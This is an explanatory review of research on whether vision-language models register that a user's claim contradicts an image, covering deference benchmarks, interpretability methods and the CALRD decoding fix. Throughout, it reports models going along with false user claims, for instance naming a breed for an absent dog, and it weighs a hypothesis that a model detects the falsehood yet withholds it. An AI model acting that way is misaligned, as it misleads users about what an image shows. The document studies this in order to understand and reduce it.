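# Do Vision-Language Models Register That a User's Claim Contradicts the Image?

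## What it would mean for a model to register a contradiction

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. Suppose a user uploads a photo of an empty park bench and writes, "The dog on the bench looks tired; what breed is it?" The picture supports replying that there is no dog (the image answer), while the user's sentence supports naming a breed (the claim answer). A model that replies "It looks like a golden retriever" has deferred to the claim. Deference here describes only the model's output and implies no motive.

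A model registers the contradiction if some internal state differs because the sentence and the photo disagree. This criterion is weak, because a model could meet it without correctly representing what the photo shows. Even a model that does represent the photo correctly could fail to use that information in its reply.

### How often models go along

*PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to the bench. It asks ten models four questions about each of 258 photographs. The first is whether a visible object is there, and the second is whether an absent look-alike is there, such as a magazine where the photo shows a newspaper. The other two presuppose that an absent object is present by asking where it is. One asks about the look-alike and the other about an ordinary absent object. Averaged over fifteen runs (ten models, five of them in two modes), the models confirmed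 that the visible object was there 97% of the time and denied that the look-alike was there 78% of the time. When they were asked where the look-alike was, only 44% of replies avoided accepting the premise.

Nothing on an empty bench looks like a dog, so the better comparison is with cases where the presupposed object has no look-alike in the image. The average in those cases was 73%, but scores varied widely. In ordinary mode, Qwen3.5-Plus reached 94% and Gemma-3-4B-IT reached 19%.

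A false hint has a similar effect. *PENDULUM* (Rahman, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) tests five models on about 2,000 human-written questions covering 751 images. Each question comes in three forms: neutral, with a correct hint, and with a false one ("I see a wolf there", for a photo of a dog). The hints use a suggestive tone because that tone had drawn the most agreement in MM-SY, an earlier dialogue benchmark. With the false hint, Qwen-VL-Max fell from 65% correct to 50%, Janus-Pro-7B fell from 48% to 28%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost four points. On puzzle images, Qwen-VL-Max scored 43% without a hint, 100% with a correct one and 3% with a false one, about what a model that copies the hint would score.

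GPT-5's accuracy appears unaffected by false hints, but the reported figures may be wrong. They exactly match its neutral accuracy in all six image categories, yet a separate table shows 5% of its answers changing from right to wrong. An equal number of changes from wrong to right could in principle explain the match, but six exact ties make a copying error more likely.

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) applied more pressure in *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3*. They showed twelve small and medium open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) a photo with a false claim and asked for AGREE or DISAGREE. If the model disagreed, they pushed harder in a second message. The claims misnamed an object, misdescribed an attribute, denied a visible object, gave a wrong count or added an appeal to authority. Some were as simple as "I think this is a cat", while others cited invented statistics. Across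 6,400 prompts per model, final agreement ranged from 3.7% for SmolVLM-500M to 99.5% for PaliGemma2-10B. LLaVA-v1.6-7B's agreement rose from 9.6% after the first message to 60.2% by the end, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B's rose only from 7.8% to 8.5%.

These rates are probably better evidence of how much the models differ than of how any one model behaves. The protocol opens with the claim, so an AGREE does not show that the model could have read the photo correctly without it. The model must also give a one-word verdict, so it cannot hedge. The two LFM-2-VL models, which differ several-fold in size, have identical agreement figures throughout and share their first-turn rate of 80.7% with BLIP-2, an unrelated model. A fixed tendency to answer AGREE, or a scoring error, could produce these matches more easily than three separate readings of the images.

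Such numbers may also reflect something other than deference to the user. *FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models in ten-turn conversations about 1,080 images. From the fourth turn on, the user's messages misdescribed the same object, for example by calling a train a bus. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-4.1 each corrected about 59% of the false descriptions, while GPT-5, a newer model from the same company as GPT-4.1, corrected about 8%. Ma and colleagues warn that a model that doesn't correct the user may simply be cooperating, since it is obvious which vehicle the user means, or may have failed to detect the error. For GPT-5, a failure to detect the error seems less likely, because it had the highest neutral accuracy of the five models in *PENDULUM*, though on other images. Overall, the models corrected 56% of wrong identities, 41% of wrong attributes and only 15%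 of wrong locations.

### From the photo to the reply

All of these measure outputs. Following the bench photo through a typical model helps show what could produce those outputs.

A vision encoder cuts the photo into patches and produces a vector for each. A small connecting network converts these vectors to the size the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the resulting image tokens in one sequence with the tokens of the user's message. The image tokens usually come first, followed by "The", "dog", "on" and so on.

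The language model is a stack of layers (32 in LLaVA-1.6-7B). At each layer, it has one vector per token, called the hidden state. Attention adds a weighted mix of information from other tokens to each token's hidden state, and a further step transforms the result. The reply begins at the last token of the prompt, called the answer position. There, the model's output step turns the final hidden state into a score for every word in its vocabulary.

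In most of these models, each token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it. So if the photo comes first, the states at the image tokens are the same whether the user then mentions a dog or a pigeon. Any trace of a contradiction has to arise later, at the words of the message or at the answer position.

In Qwen3-VL-4B, the answer position can get the image information it needs without attending directly to the image tokens. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests this with attention knockout, which blocks attention along chosen routes. Cutting the direct route from the image tokens to the last token had a negligible effect on accuracy, while disrupting the route through the words of the question caused substantial drops. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) reports a compatible pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Across six tasks, the information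 about the answer that only the visual side carries decays with depth, and the information that only the language side carries rises sharply in the late layers.

What a knockout can prove depends on how it is done. The version in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) adds minus infinity to the attention scores between the chosen answer positions and the image tokens, which sets those attention weights to zero and rescales the rest. States from before the cut don't change, so if the state for the word "bench" already encodes that the seat is empty, the cut does not remove that information.

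In the bench example, the visual evidence may therefore reach the reply through the tokens "dog" and "bench", which are also part of the false claim.

### Four ways to a wrong answer

"Golden retriever" could come out of this process for any of four reasons.

1. **Lost in encoding.** The image tokens do not distinguish an empty bench from an occupied one, and no later layer can recover the difference. This is unlikely for a large, well-lit bench and quite possible for a small or camouflaged object.
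2. **Never delivered.** The image tokens carry the difference, but attention does not move it to the answer position.
3. **Outweighed.** The evidence of an empty bench reaches the answer position, and so does the pull of the user's sentence towards a breed name. The sentence wins.
4. **Revised.** The claim has changed the model's estimate of what is in the photo. A shadow under the slats now counts as a dog, and at the answer position no contrary reading remains for the claim to outweigh.

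A neutral question can help separate these possibilities. If the model answers "no" to "Is there a dog on the bench?", its image tokens must carry the relevant information, barring a lucky guess. Wang and colleagues found that in reasoning mode, where the model writes out its reasoning before replying, more than two thirds of the errors on presupposed look-alikes came on items that the same model had answered correctly when asked plainly. Loss in encoding cannot explain most of those errors, but failed delivery still could, because the words of the question help carry the visual information and those words differ between the two questions.

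It is harder to tell an outweighed reading from a revised one. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models' written reasoning, uses a coding scheme that comes close to this distinction. One signal is a description of the image that shifts towards the user's wrong belief even though the image is unambiguous, which would fit a revised reading. Another is a correct visual conclusion that the model then reverses without citing new visual evidence, which fits an outweighed reading better. Both signals depend on the written reasoning reflecting the computation that produced the answer.

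Revising an answer is also not always an error. A person standing next to the bench knows things that a blurred photo does not show, though their word adds little to a sharp photo of the whole bench. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) cautions against always trusting the image over the text, and suggests that a system may do better to signal the disagreement, ask for clarification or abstain.

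A model could register the contradiction before giving either an outweighed or a revised answer. Concealment, the hypothesis that the model has determined that the claim is false and withholds that verdict, requires much more, because the model must still hold the correct verdict when it replies. The hypothesis therefore can't apply to a model whose estimate the claim has already changed.

Testing whether a model registers a contradiction also needs its own control. An internal state that differs between photos of a bench with and without a dog may encode only the dog, and one that differs between a message about a dog and a message about the weather may encode only the word "dog". To isolate the contradiction, an experimenter has to pair each photo with each message and look for a difference that depends on the combination.

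### What the measuring tools can show

The definitions of layer readout, probes and steering below follow *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally.

Layer readout, also known as the logit lens, applies the model's output step to a middle layer. It computes $W_U h_\ell$, where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ is the matrix that converts hidden states to word scores. In the bench example, "no" might score highest at a middle layer and "golden" at the last. But middle layers may not store information in the format that the output step expects, and the model may not use a word that a researcher can recover from a state. The tool is also better suited to tasks with one-word answers than to the bench example, where a correction could begin with "There", "I" or "Actually".

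A linear probe is a simple classifier, $\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b)$, which a researcher trains on hidden states $h_\ell$ with known labels, here "dog present" and "dog absent". High accuracy shows that a linear rule can predict the label from the hidden states, but not that later layers use this information. The probe may also have learned to detect something that often appears with dogs, such as leashes. A common check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the original probe.

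AUC is a way to score such a probe. It is the chance that the probe gives a higher "absent" score to a random photo of an empty bench than to a random photo of a bench with a dog, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Because AUC measures ranking, a probe with a high AUC can still misclassify many photos at a particular cut-off. Like accuracy, AUC doesn't measure whether the model uses the information the probe found.

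A token's attention share is the fraction of its attention weight that goes to the image tokens. A low share at the answer position does not show that the photo had little influence, because the knockouts in Qwen3-VL-4B show that visual information can reach that position through the words of the question. A high share does not guarantee a correct reading either. In 50 matched pairs, Wang and colleagues found that average attention per answer token to the region of the look-alike object was 17.4% higher when the question presupposed the absent object than when it asked plainly.

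Activation patching changes a model's internal states instead of only reading them. A researcher might copy the state at the answer position from a run with the neutral question "What is on the bench?" into the run with the false claim, and check whether the reply becomes "nothing". If it does, that state can influence the answer, though the result doesn't show how the model normally reaches its answer. An unchanged reply is weaker evidence against such influence, because a transformer (the type of network in these models) can hold the same information in several places.

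Steering adds a chosen direction $v$ to the hidden state while the model answers, $\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the bench example, $v$ could be the average state on prompts where the model corrects the user minus the average state on prompts where it goes along with the user. If adding $v$ makes the model reject the claim about the dog, the direction has a causal effect on rejection. But the direction may have no particular connection with the photo. The same vector might make the model deny a dog that is there, so the test also needs photos that contain a dog. Barez and colleagues add that a direction found on one model or task often fails on others, and that it can work through pathways the model does not ordinarily use.

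### Which experiments contain a false claim

Much of the internal evidence comes from conflicts that are similar to the bench example but not the same. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) makes one relevant distinction, between POPE, a benchmark that asks directly whether an object is present, and NOPE, whose questions presuppose an object that is absent. Other studies change the source of the conflict or remove the visual evidence.

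| Setting | Version for the bench | Is there a false claim? | Main difference from a user's false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's assertion or pushback | "There is a dog on the bench." After a denial: "Look again." | Yes, the user states it | None for the assertion; pushback adds the model's own earlier reply |
| False context | A passage before the question describes a dog asleep on the bench | Yes, the passage states it | The person asking may not endorse it |
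| Wrong retrieved report | A search tool returns a caption that belongs to another photo | Yes, the document states it | The system supplied the source, perhaps as an authority |
| Question that presupposes an absent object | "What breed is the dog on the bench?" | Yes, by implication | Nobody asserts the dog, and the form demands a breed |
| Plain yes/no question about an absent object | "Is there a dog on the bench?" | No | The question invites the correct answer |
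| Blank image | A grey rectangle, with any question about the bench | Only if the wording states or presupposes something | There is no scene to misread |
| Image against stored knowledge | A photo of a blue banana: "What colour is this?" | No | The rival answer comes from training, not from the prompt |

The bench message fits two of these rows. "Looks tired" describes the dog as if the user and the model could both see it, and "what breed is it?" also presupposes that there is a dog.

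Wang and colleagues' results are the clearest reason not to assume that a finding from one row holds in another. When they replaced a plain question with one that presupposed the absent look-alike was there, keeping the photo and the look-alike the same, average accuracy fell from 78% to 44%. A probe that detects absence while the model answers "Is there a dog?" may be picking up the judgment needed to answer that question. The user doesn't ask for that judgment in the bench message, so the model may never compute it.

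*Describe, Don't Ask* (2026) argues that training a model on questions about things that are always present conditions it to accept the premise of any question. In its examples, versions of Qwen3.5-9B trained on questions and answers described oranges when the photo showed strawberries, while a version trained to write captions named the actual fruit and rejected the question. These are selected examples, with no rate given, but they suggest that a model may defer for reasons that have little to do with pleasing the user. If so, a model that accepts a false premise in a question might still disagree when a user falsely states outright that there is a dog.

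When a user disputes a model's answer, the prompt already contains that answer. If the model has replied that the bench is empty, it can repeat this without using the image tokens again. A model that keeps its answer in the second turn may therefore be relying more on its own earlier reply than on the photo.

A blank image gives the model no correct visual reading for the claim to outweigh, so an experiment with one can test whether the model registers missing evidence, but not whether it registers evidence against a claim. The blue banana photo does contain a definite answer, and a layer readout can track the single words "blue" and "yellow" from layer to layer. But "yellow" comes from the model's weights, so the prompt contains no false sentence whose influence an experimenter could trace or block. A component that helps the model answer "blue" instead of "yellow" may have no effect when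 the user mentions a dog that isn't in the image.

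## The view that the correct answer forms and is then overridden

If the user's claim outweighs a correct reading of the photo, a layer readout might show a middle layer favouring the answer that matches the image and the last layers favouring the answer that matches the claim. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report this pattern in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* and call it late-layer textual override. On their account, the model has read the photo correctly by the middle layers, but the later layers fail to preserve the result. If so, improving the model's visual perception would do little to make it defer less to the user.

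### Where the preference turns

The Conflict-VQA test set has 5,969 questions about photographs. They cover whether an object is present, its colour, number, location or other attributes, and what someone is doing. For each question, GPT-4o wrote two passages of three to five sentences that differ in a single statement. For a photo of a man with grey hair, one passage says his hair appears grey and the other says it appears blonde. The false statement comes from a context passage rather than the user, so this is a false-context conflict. Two researchers checked every item and threw out about 8% of the candidates.

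The layer analysis uses only the questions that a model answers correctly in all five trials with the true passage. Without this filter, a wrong answer under the false passage might only mean that the model can't tell gray hair from blonde in that photo, in which case there was no correct answer to override. The filter keeps 1,212 questions for LLaVA-1.5, 2,506 for LLaVA-1.6 and 5,252 for Qwen3-VL. But the true passage states the answer, so a model could pass all five trials by copying "gray" from the text. Asking each question with no passage would have been a better check that the model can read the photo.

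For each remaining question, Li and colleagues apply a layer readout at the answer position and compute the Modal Dominance Ratio (MDR):

$$\mathrm{MDR}^{(\ell)} = \log \frac{P^{(\ell)}(\text{image answer})}{P^{(\ell)}(\text{claim answer})}$$

A positive value means that layer $\ell$ favours the image answer over the claim answer. The paper's main example is a photo of a yellow banana beside brown doughnuts, with a passage saying the banana appears brown. LLaVA-1.6 answers "brown". The probabilities below are invented but follow the same pattern as that case.

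| Layer | P("yellow") | P("brown") | MDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0006 | 0.00004 | +2.71 |
| 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | +2.64 |
| Last | 0.01 | 0.60 | −4.09 |

In the real case, the MDR peaked around layer 15, before "yellow" became the top word by layers 19 to 21. "Brown" then replaced it, and "yellow" fell to about tenth place. The MDR compares only two words, so it can be large even when the readout gives both of them almost no probability.

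To locate the turn, Li and colleagues compute the entropy of each layer's readout, which measures how widely it spreads probability over the vocabulary. The largest drop in entropy marks where the readout begins to settle, between 25% and 40% of the way through their models. From that layer on, they compare each layer's readout with the next one's using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The transition layer is the one just before the largest divergence, layer 21 of 32 in the banana example. They then subtract the average MDR before the transition from the average after it.

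In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the one model for which they give these figures, the result was negative (a shift toward the text) in 85% of failures. It was positive in 89% of correct answers given despite a false passage and in 91% of correct answers given with a true one. Jumps occurred at about the same depth in failures as in correct answers with a true passage, so a jump alone does not predict whether the model will fail. The average MDR for failures was positive through the early and middle layers and turned negative only in the late layers.

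Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already found similar reversals in *MLLM can see?*. They took captions in which LLaVA-1.5-7B had named objects that weren't in the photo, and read out each layer's next-word predictions just before the false word. Words for objects in the photo ranked above the false word mainly in layers 20 to 28, but fell below it by the last layer. In 91% of cases the false word was also a likely continuation with the photo removed, which suggests that it came from the model's language habits. No user made a false claim in this experiment, though. A caption can also continue with any of several real objects, so a true word that falls in rank isn't clearly a correct answer that the model abandoned.

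The best causal evidence comes from text-only models. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models worked examples with wrong answers. Up to a critical layer, the answers read out from the model's layers behaved much as they did with correct examples, but after that layer they became less accurate. Disabling late attention heads that copied the wrong answers reduced this drop in accuracy. A false statement from a user may work differently, since *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) finds that a user's wrong opinion prevents a strong preference for the correct answer from forming.

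### Putting the earlier answer back

If the answer the image supports is still more probable at the transition layer, a change to the decoding step could restore it. Li and colleagues' method, CALRD (Conflict-Aware Layer Reference Decoding), attempts this for each word of the reply, without retraining or labels identifying the answer the photo supports.

1. Find the transition layer and its top word, $w^*$. The probability of $w^*$ at that layer is the anchor confidence, $D_{\text{conf}}$.
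2. Divide the final probability of $w^*$ by its probability at the transition layer, and cap the result at 1. This is the retention, $\rho$.
3. Compute the blending weight $\lambda = D_{\text{conf}}(1-\rho)$.
4. Mix the word scores of the last layer, $\phi^{(N)}$, with those of the transition layer: $\phi' = (1-\lambda)\,\phi^{(N)} + \lambda\,\phi^{(L_{\text{trans}})}$. Choose the next word from the mixture.

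With the invented banana numbers, $w^*$ is "yellow", $D_{\text{conf}}$ is 0.70, and $\rho$ is 0.01/0.70, or about 0.014, so $\lambda = 0.70 \times 0.986 = 0.69$. Whenever $w^*$ loses probability, $\lambda$ equals the size of the loss, here 0.70 − 0.01.

Mixing the scores also averages the two layers' MDRs with the same weights, because the difference between two words' scores equals the log of their probability ratio. The new MDR is 0.31 × (−4.09) + 0.69 × 2.64 = +0.55, which puts "yellow" back ahead of "brown". If the transition layer had given "yellow" only 0.30 and "brown" 0.10, its weight would drop from 0.69 to 0.29, the new MDR would be about −2.6, and the model would still output "brown". CALRD therefore restores an answer mainly when the transition layer already gave it a high probability.

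Li and colleagues tested it on all of Conflict-VQA, without the filter, and on PhD-icc, which is part of a benchmark of yes/no questions about photos from *PhD* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024). In PhD-icc, a passage that contradicts the photo comes before each question, and the correct answer is "yes" for exactly half of the questions. The table gives accuracy in percent when the model always chooses its top-scoring word.

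| Model | Conflict-VQA, true passage | Conflict-VQA, false passage | Same, with CALRD | PhD-icc | PhD-icc, with CALRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 50.7 | 39.6 | 44.1 | 41.1 | 49.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 38.7 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 27.7 | 36.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 54.9 | 42.4 | 49.5 | 28.2 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.2 | 65.6 | 70.2 | 51.3 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3 | 75.6 | 77.4 | 60.3 | 63.7 |

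Every model improves on both tests. Earlier methods that also use earlier layers are less reliable. DoLa, which contrasts late layers with early ones, lowers InstructBLIP's accuracy on Conflict-VQA from 39.6% to 32.7%, and DeCo, the method from Wang, Chen and colleagues, lowers Qwen2.5-VL's by about two points. Choosing the transition layer separately for each word also seems to matter. With a fixed layer three quarters of the way up, LLaVA-1.6 gets only about half of the full gain, reaching 45.9%.

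The first three columns allow a rougher but more informative comparison between the accuracy a model loses to the false passage and the accuracy it regains with CALRD. LLaVA-1.6 loses 12.5 points and regains 7.2. Qwen3-VL, the strongest of the five models, loses 15.7 and regains 1.8, so nearly all of the loss remains. LLaVA-1.5 loses only 2.5 points and gains 5.7, so it is more accurate with a false passage and CALRD than with a true passage and ordinary decoding. More than half of the 5.7-point gain must come from fixing errors that the false passage didn't cause.

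CALRD also raises Qwen3-VL's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from 88.5 to 91.6 on POPE's plain questions, which contain no false claim. Li and colleagues suggest that late-layer override may also be common when no claim conflicts with the image. Alternatively, blending in an earlier layer may improve yes/no answers for reasons unrelated to override.

### How much of the shift comes from the selection

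The 85% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A case counts as a failure if the model ends on the claim answer, so failures have a negative MDR at the last layer by definition, while successes have a positive one. If the middle-layer readouts were pure noise around zero, most failures would still show a shift toward text and most successes a shift toward the image, even if no middle layer had held a correct answer.

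Li and colleagues can correctly reply that this doesn't explain why the MDR of failures was positive before the transition, which is the most important part of their result. But a minority of strongly positive cases can make an average positive. A count of the failures in which the image answer was the top word at some middle layer would be more informative than the direction of the shift. The closest figure comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues' captions. Among the words that the last layer rated as plausible, the one with the highest probability anywhere in layers 20 to 28 named a real object 62% of the time. For layers 15 to 28, it did so 71% of the time.

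Their other reply relies on CALRD, which makes its choices without using the outcome of a case or the correct answer. If the transition layer's preferences were noise, mixing them in shouldn't make a model better at naming colours or counting objects. This answers the selection problem well for LLaVA-1.6 but only weakly for Qwen3-VL, where the gain on Conflict-VQA is under two points.

### Whether a middle layer has a preference to lose

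A positive MDR at layer 8 may not reflect a preference. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tracked the margin between the correct word's score and its best rival's while models answered POPE questions. In LLaVA-1.5, which also has 32 layers, this margin gave no useful signal in layers 0 to 16 and began to emerge only around layer 21. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the plain readout as often gibberish in early layers and informative in the final third of a network, which begins at about layer 21 in a 32-layer model.

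Another doubt about the calculation is that Li and colleagues' printed formula omits a normalisation step. These models normalise the final hidden state before the output step, and Mann and colleagues apply the same normalisation to middle layers, as does *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of letter counting in text-only models. The omission may be shorthand, but if Li and colleagues' code also leaves out normalisation, some early MDRs could even have the wrong sign, because normalisation rescales each component of the hidden state separately.

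Li and colleagues could drop their claim about the early layers and keep most of their argument. In the banana case, "yellow" is the top word at layers 19 to 21, close to where Mann and colleagues see the correct answer emerge. Li and colleagues would then be claiming that the image answer leads for only a few layers, about two thirds of the way through the network, rather than for most of it.

Even there, the readout is biased. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it favours some words over others until the very end of the network, whatever the model goes on to predict. *In-Context Fixation* (2026), on misleading example labels in text-only models, addresses this by comparing conditions under the same readout, so that any shared bias cancels. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, readout accuracy was near 100% at layers 9 to 11 with or without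 the misleading labels. By layer 14 it had fallen to 0% with them and to 49% in the control condition, so a late decline can happen without anything misleading in the prompt.

The same defence works for only half of Li and colleagues' finding. Failures and successes share a readout, so its biases can't easily explain why the two groups diverge in the late layers. But those biases could explain why both groups start out favouring the image answer, which is the evidence that a correct answer formed. In Conflict-VQA, the image answer is nearly always the original answer from the source dataset, while the claim answer is a substitute chosen to be wrong. If the original answers also tend to be more common, a middle layer could favour them without using the photo.

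The banana is a problem case because "yellow" is both the colour in the photo and the colour any language model has learned to associate with bananas. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) separated the two by recolouring objects in photos, for example making a strawberry blue. When they asked LLaVA-NeXT (the family that includes LLaVA-1.6) what colour *most* strawberries are, the readout favoured the learned colour in the middle-to-late layers and often switched to the photo's colour at the end. When they asked about *this* strawberry, the readout favoured the photo's colour by the middle layers and rarely switched away from it.

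Li and colleagues asked about a particular banana, so the second result suggests that "yellow" came at least partly from the photo. A direct test would keep the design but reverse the colours, pairing a photo of a brown banana with a passage calling it yellow. If the middle layers then favour "brown", they are using information from the image.

Li and colleagues suggest that the override happens because the deeper layers, which learned mostly from text, keep strong language biases that displace the visual information. The strawberry results raise a different problem for this explanation, because the late layers of LLaVA-NeXT moved toward the photo even when the question was about strawberries in general and the learned colour was correct. The late copying heads that Halawi and colleagues found would fit both results better. Such heads can push a model toward "brown" if the passage contains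 the word, but the prompt about the blue strawberry contains no colour word for them to copy. Nobody has yet shown that heads of this kind cause the override in LLaVA-1.6.

The effect of late layers also varies by model. *Spotlight and Shadow* (2026) measured hallucination rates at each layer. The rates generally fell with depth in LLaVA-1.5, but in LLaVA-NeXT they fell and then rose again in the deeper layers. So LLaVA-1.6, the source of the 85% and 89% figures, may belong to a family that is unusually prone to late reversals. The starting premise that models consistently favour text is also too broad. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) finds that the preference often reverses when a prompt contradicts what a model has learned, and that it changes with the order of the inputs, the dataset and the model family. In Conflict-VQA, Qwen3-VL gives the image answer to about three quarters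 of the questions despite the false passage.

### Why so few failures are repaired

On PhD-icc, CALRD raises LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 27.72% to 36.35%. Without CALRD, the model was wrong on 72.28% of the questions, so the net gain equals about one in eight of those errors. For Qwen3-VL, it equals about one in twelve.

LLaVA-1.5's gain may not reflect better use of the photo. Its starting accuracy is far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so almost any disturbance to its answers would raise it. Flipping a random 19% of them would produce the same improvement. A general shift toward "yes" or toward "no" could also have contributed. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) showed that several earlier decoding methods had improved LLaVA-1.5's POPE scores largely by making it say "yes" more often. Adding an instruction to answer "yes" where possible produced comparable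 gains. On a dataset where the model already said "yes" too often, the same decoding methods made it perform worse.

Liu and colleagues guard against this by scoring models on the harmonic mean of their accuracy on "yes" questions and on "no" questions, which is zero for a model that always gives the same answer. LLaVA-1.5 scores 0.011 on PhD-icc. If their set-up is close enough to Li and colleagues' to combine the two results, the model was right on about 55% of one kind of question and under 1% of the other. Li and colleagues report only overall accuracy for PhD-icc, so we can't tell from their figures whether CALRD improved accuracy on both kinds of question or shifted answers between "yes" and "no".

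These explanations fit some results better than others. Both Qwen models improve on PhD-icc even though they start above 50%, where random flips would lower the score. Many Conflict-VQA questions ask for a colour or a number, which a push toward "yes" can't supply. So CALRD probably does recover some correct answers.

The low repair rate still counts against the view that override explains most deference. LLaVA-1.5 scores 0.443 on Liu and colleagues' measure when it answers the same questions without a passage, so the passage clearly causes much of the failure on PhD-icc. If most of these failures contained a confident image answer at the transition layer, CALRD should restore far more than one in eight. Li and colleagues can reply that CALRD is cautious by design because it averages two layers, so a strong late preference for the claim can survive the mixing. They can also point out that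 the net figure subtracts any correct answers that CALRD makes wrong. But the first reply partly supports the objection, since the transition layer gets a small weight only when it wasn't confident in a word that it later lost.

In many failures, the image answer probably scores higher than the claim answer in some middle layers without the model being close to giving it. Even if the image answer had a high probability in those layers, that might not affect the reply. CALRD changes the word scores after the model has finished computing, so it can't show whether later layers depend on the middle-layer state. Testing that requires an intervention inside the network, such as activation patching.

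## The view that models notice what is missing and answer anyway

On a second view, the hidden states mark that something in the user's message is missing from the image, but the model still gives the kind of answer the message calls for. It could name a breed for the dog on the empty bench even if no layer favoured "there is no dog". CALRD can't restore an answer that no layer held, so its low repair rate is compatible with this view. The view is a weaker claim than late-layer override, because the state at the word "dog" could mark a mismatch with the photo without encoding what is on the bench.

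### Units that respond to absent words

Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, searched LLaVA-1.5-7B for a sign that it registers when a word refers to something missing from the image. They built VA-QA, a set of 600 pairs of photos that differ in one element, such as a dog lying in a meadow and a dog lying on a bed. They wrote a yes/no question for each photo and paired each question with both photos, so every key word appears once with a photo that matches it and once with a photo that doesn't. An experimenter needs this pairing to isolate a contradiction, although a yes/no question doesn't assert anything.

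The search covered the feed-forward step of each layer, which follows attention and processes each token separately. In this step the network computes a long list of activations, one per unit (or neuron), and converts the list into a change to the hidden state. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 352,256 of these units. For each one, Kim and colleagues compared its activations at words that matched the photo with its activations at words that didn't. They sorted both sets into bins and scored how little the two histograms overlap:

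$$S = 1 - \sum_k \sqrt{p_k\, q_k}$$

Here $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of matching and non-matching words in bin $k$. The score is 0 for identical histograms and 1 for histograms with no overlap. With two bins, a unit whose activation falls in the upper bin for 90% of non-matching words and 10% of matching ones would score 0.4. The highest-scoring units are mostly in the middle layers, and they are more active for non-matching words.

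To test whether these units affect the answer, Kim and colleagues zeroed the activations of the top 100 in each of layers 8 to 16, about a quarter of one percent of the total. Accuracy on questions with an absent word fell from 48.0% to 41.5%. Doubling the activations raised it to 50.5%. The same changes to randomly chosen units moved accuracy by at most half a percentage point. The top units therefore have a small influence on the answer.

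Reading the activations of high-scoring units works better than amplifying them. Kim and colleagues trained a small classifier on these activations and replaced the model's answer with "no" if the classifier flagged any word in the question and "yes" otherwise. They call the classifier linear in the main text, but their appendix describes a network with a hidden layer of 128 units, so its success doesn't show that a linear rule would be enough. The table gives accuracy in percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B. R-Bench asks about relations between objects. One POPE row uses absent objects chosen at random, and the other uses absent objects chosen because they often appear with what is in the photo.

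| Test set | Absent: model | Absent: detector | Present: model | Present: detector | All: model | All: detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VA-QA | 48.0 | 77.5 | 95.2 | 89.5 | 71.6 | 83.5 |
| R-Bench | 39.3 | 51.7 | 95.7 | 89.8 | 67.6 | 70.8 |
| POPE, random | 88.6 | 97.5 | 90.7 | 78.7 | 89.7 | 88.1 |
| POPE, adversarial | 68.8 | 91.5 | 90.7 | 78.2 | 79.8 | 84.8 |

The detector outputs "no" more often than the model does, which lowers accuracy on objects that are present. On random POPE questions, where the model already rejected absent objects well, this loss outweighs the gain on absent objects.

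The view that models notice what is missing and answer anyway is best tested on the questions the model got wrong. Kim and colleagues chose the units and trained the detector on questions the model had answered correctly, so the detector's 97.6% accuracy in validation is weak evidence about its accuracy on failures. The VA-QA figures allow a better estimate. The model wrongly accepted 52% of the questions with an absent word, and the detector was right on 77.5% of all the questions with an absent word. Even if the detector was right on all of the 48% that the model answered correctly, it must have flagged at least 57% of the words that the model wrongly accepted. If it caught only 94% of the absent words in the questions the model answered correctly, as it did in validation, the figure rises to about 62%.

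That is a majority of failures, which supports the view, but it is well short of 94%. This suggests that the mark is weaker or missing in many of the cases the model gets wrong. Kim and colleagues' description of the units as constantly active, whether the answer is right or wrong, seems too strong.

The gap between what the units mark and what the model answers also shrinks in a newer model. In Gemma-3-12B, the detector leaves accuracy on absent words in VA-QA unchanged at 86.7% and lowers it from 70.9% to 67.1% on R-Bench. Kim and colleagues also found that the activations weaken as the model's reply gets longer, a limit that matters for conversations. When they used the detector to correct image descriptions, they therefore had to leave out all but the latest sentence.

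The right answer to a question can be "yes" even when the question mentions something absent from the image. For example, if a photo shows an empty hanger, the answer to "Is this object used for hanging clothes?" is yes. With LLaVA-1.5, the method correctly answered 90% of a small set of such questions, so the detector doesn't simply flag every noun it can't match to the photo.

### One photo, two forms of question

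Some of LLaVA-1.5's errors may come from the form of the question. Its accuracy was 88.6% when Kim and colleagues asked questions such as "What is the dog lying on?", which doesn't name a wrong surface. They compare this with 71.5% for yes/no questions containing an absent word, but their results table shows that 71.5% is the average across yes/no questions with and without an absent word. Accuracy on those with an absent word was 48.0%, which is the right comparison.

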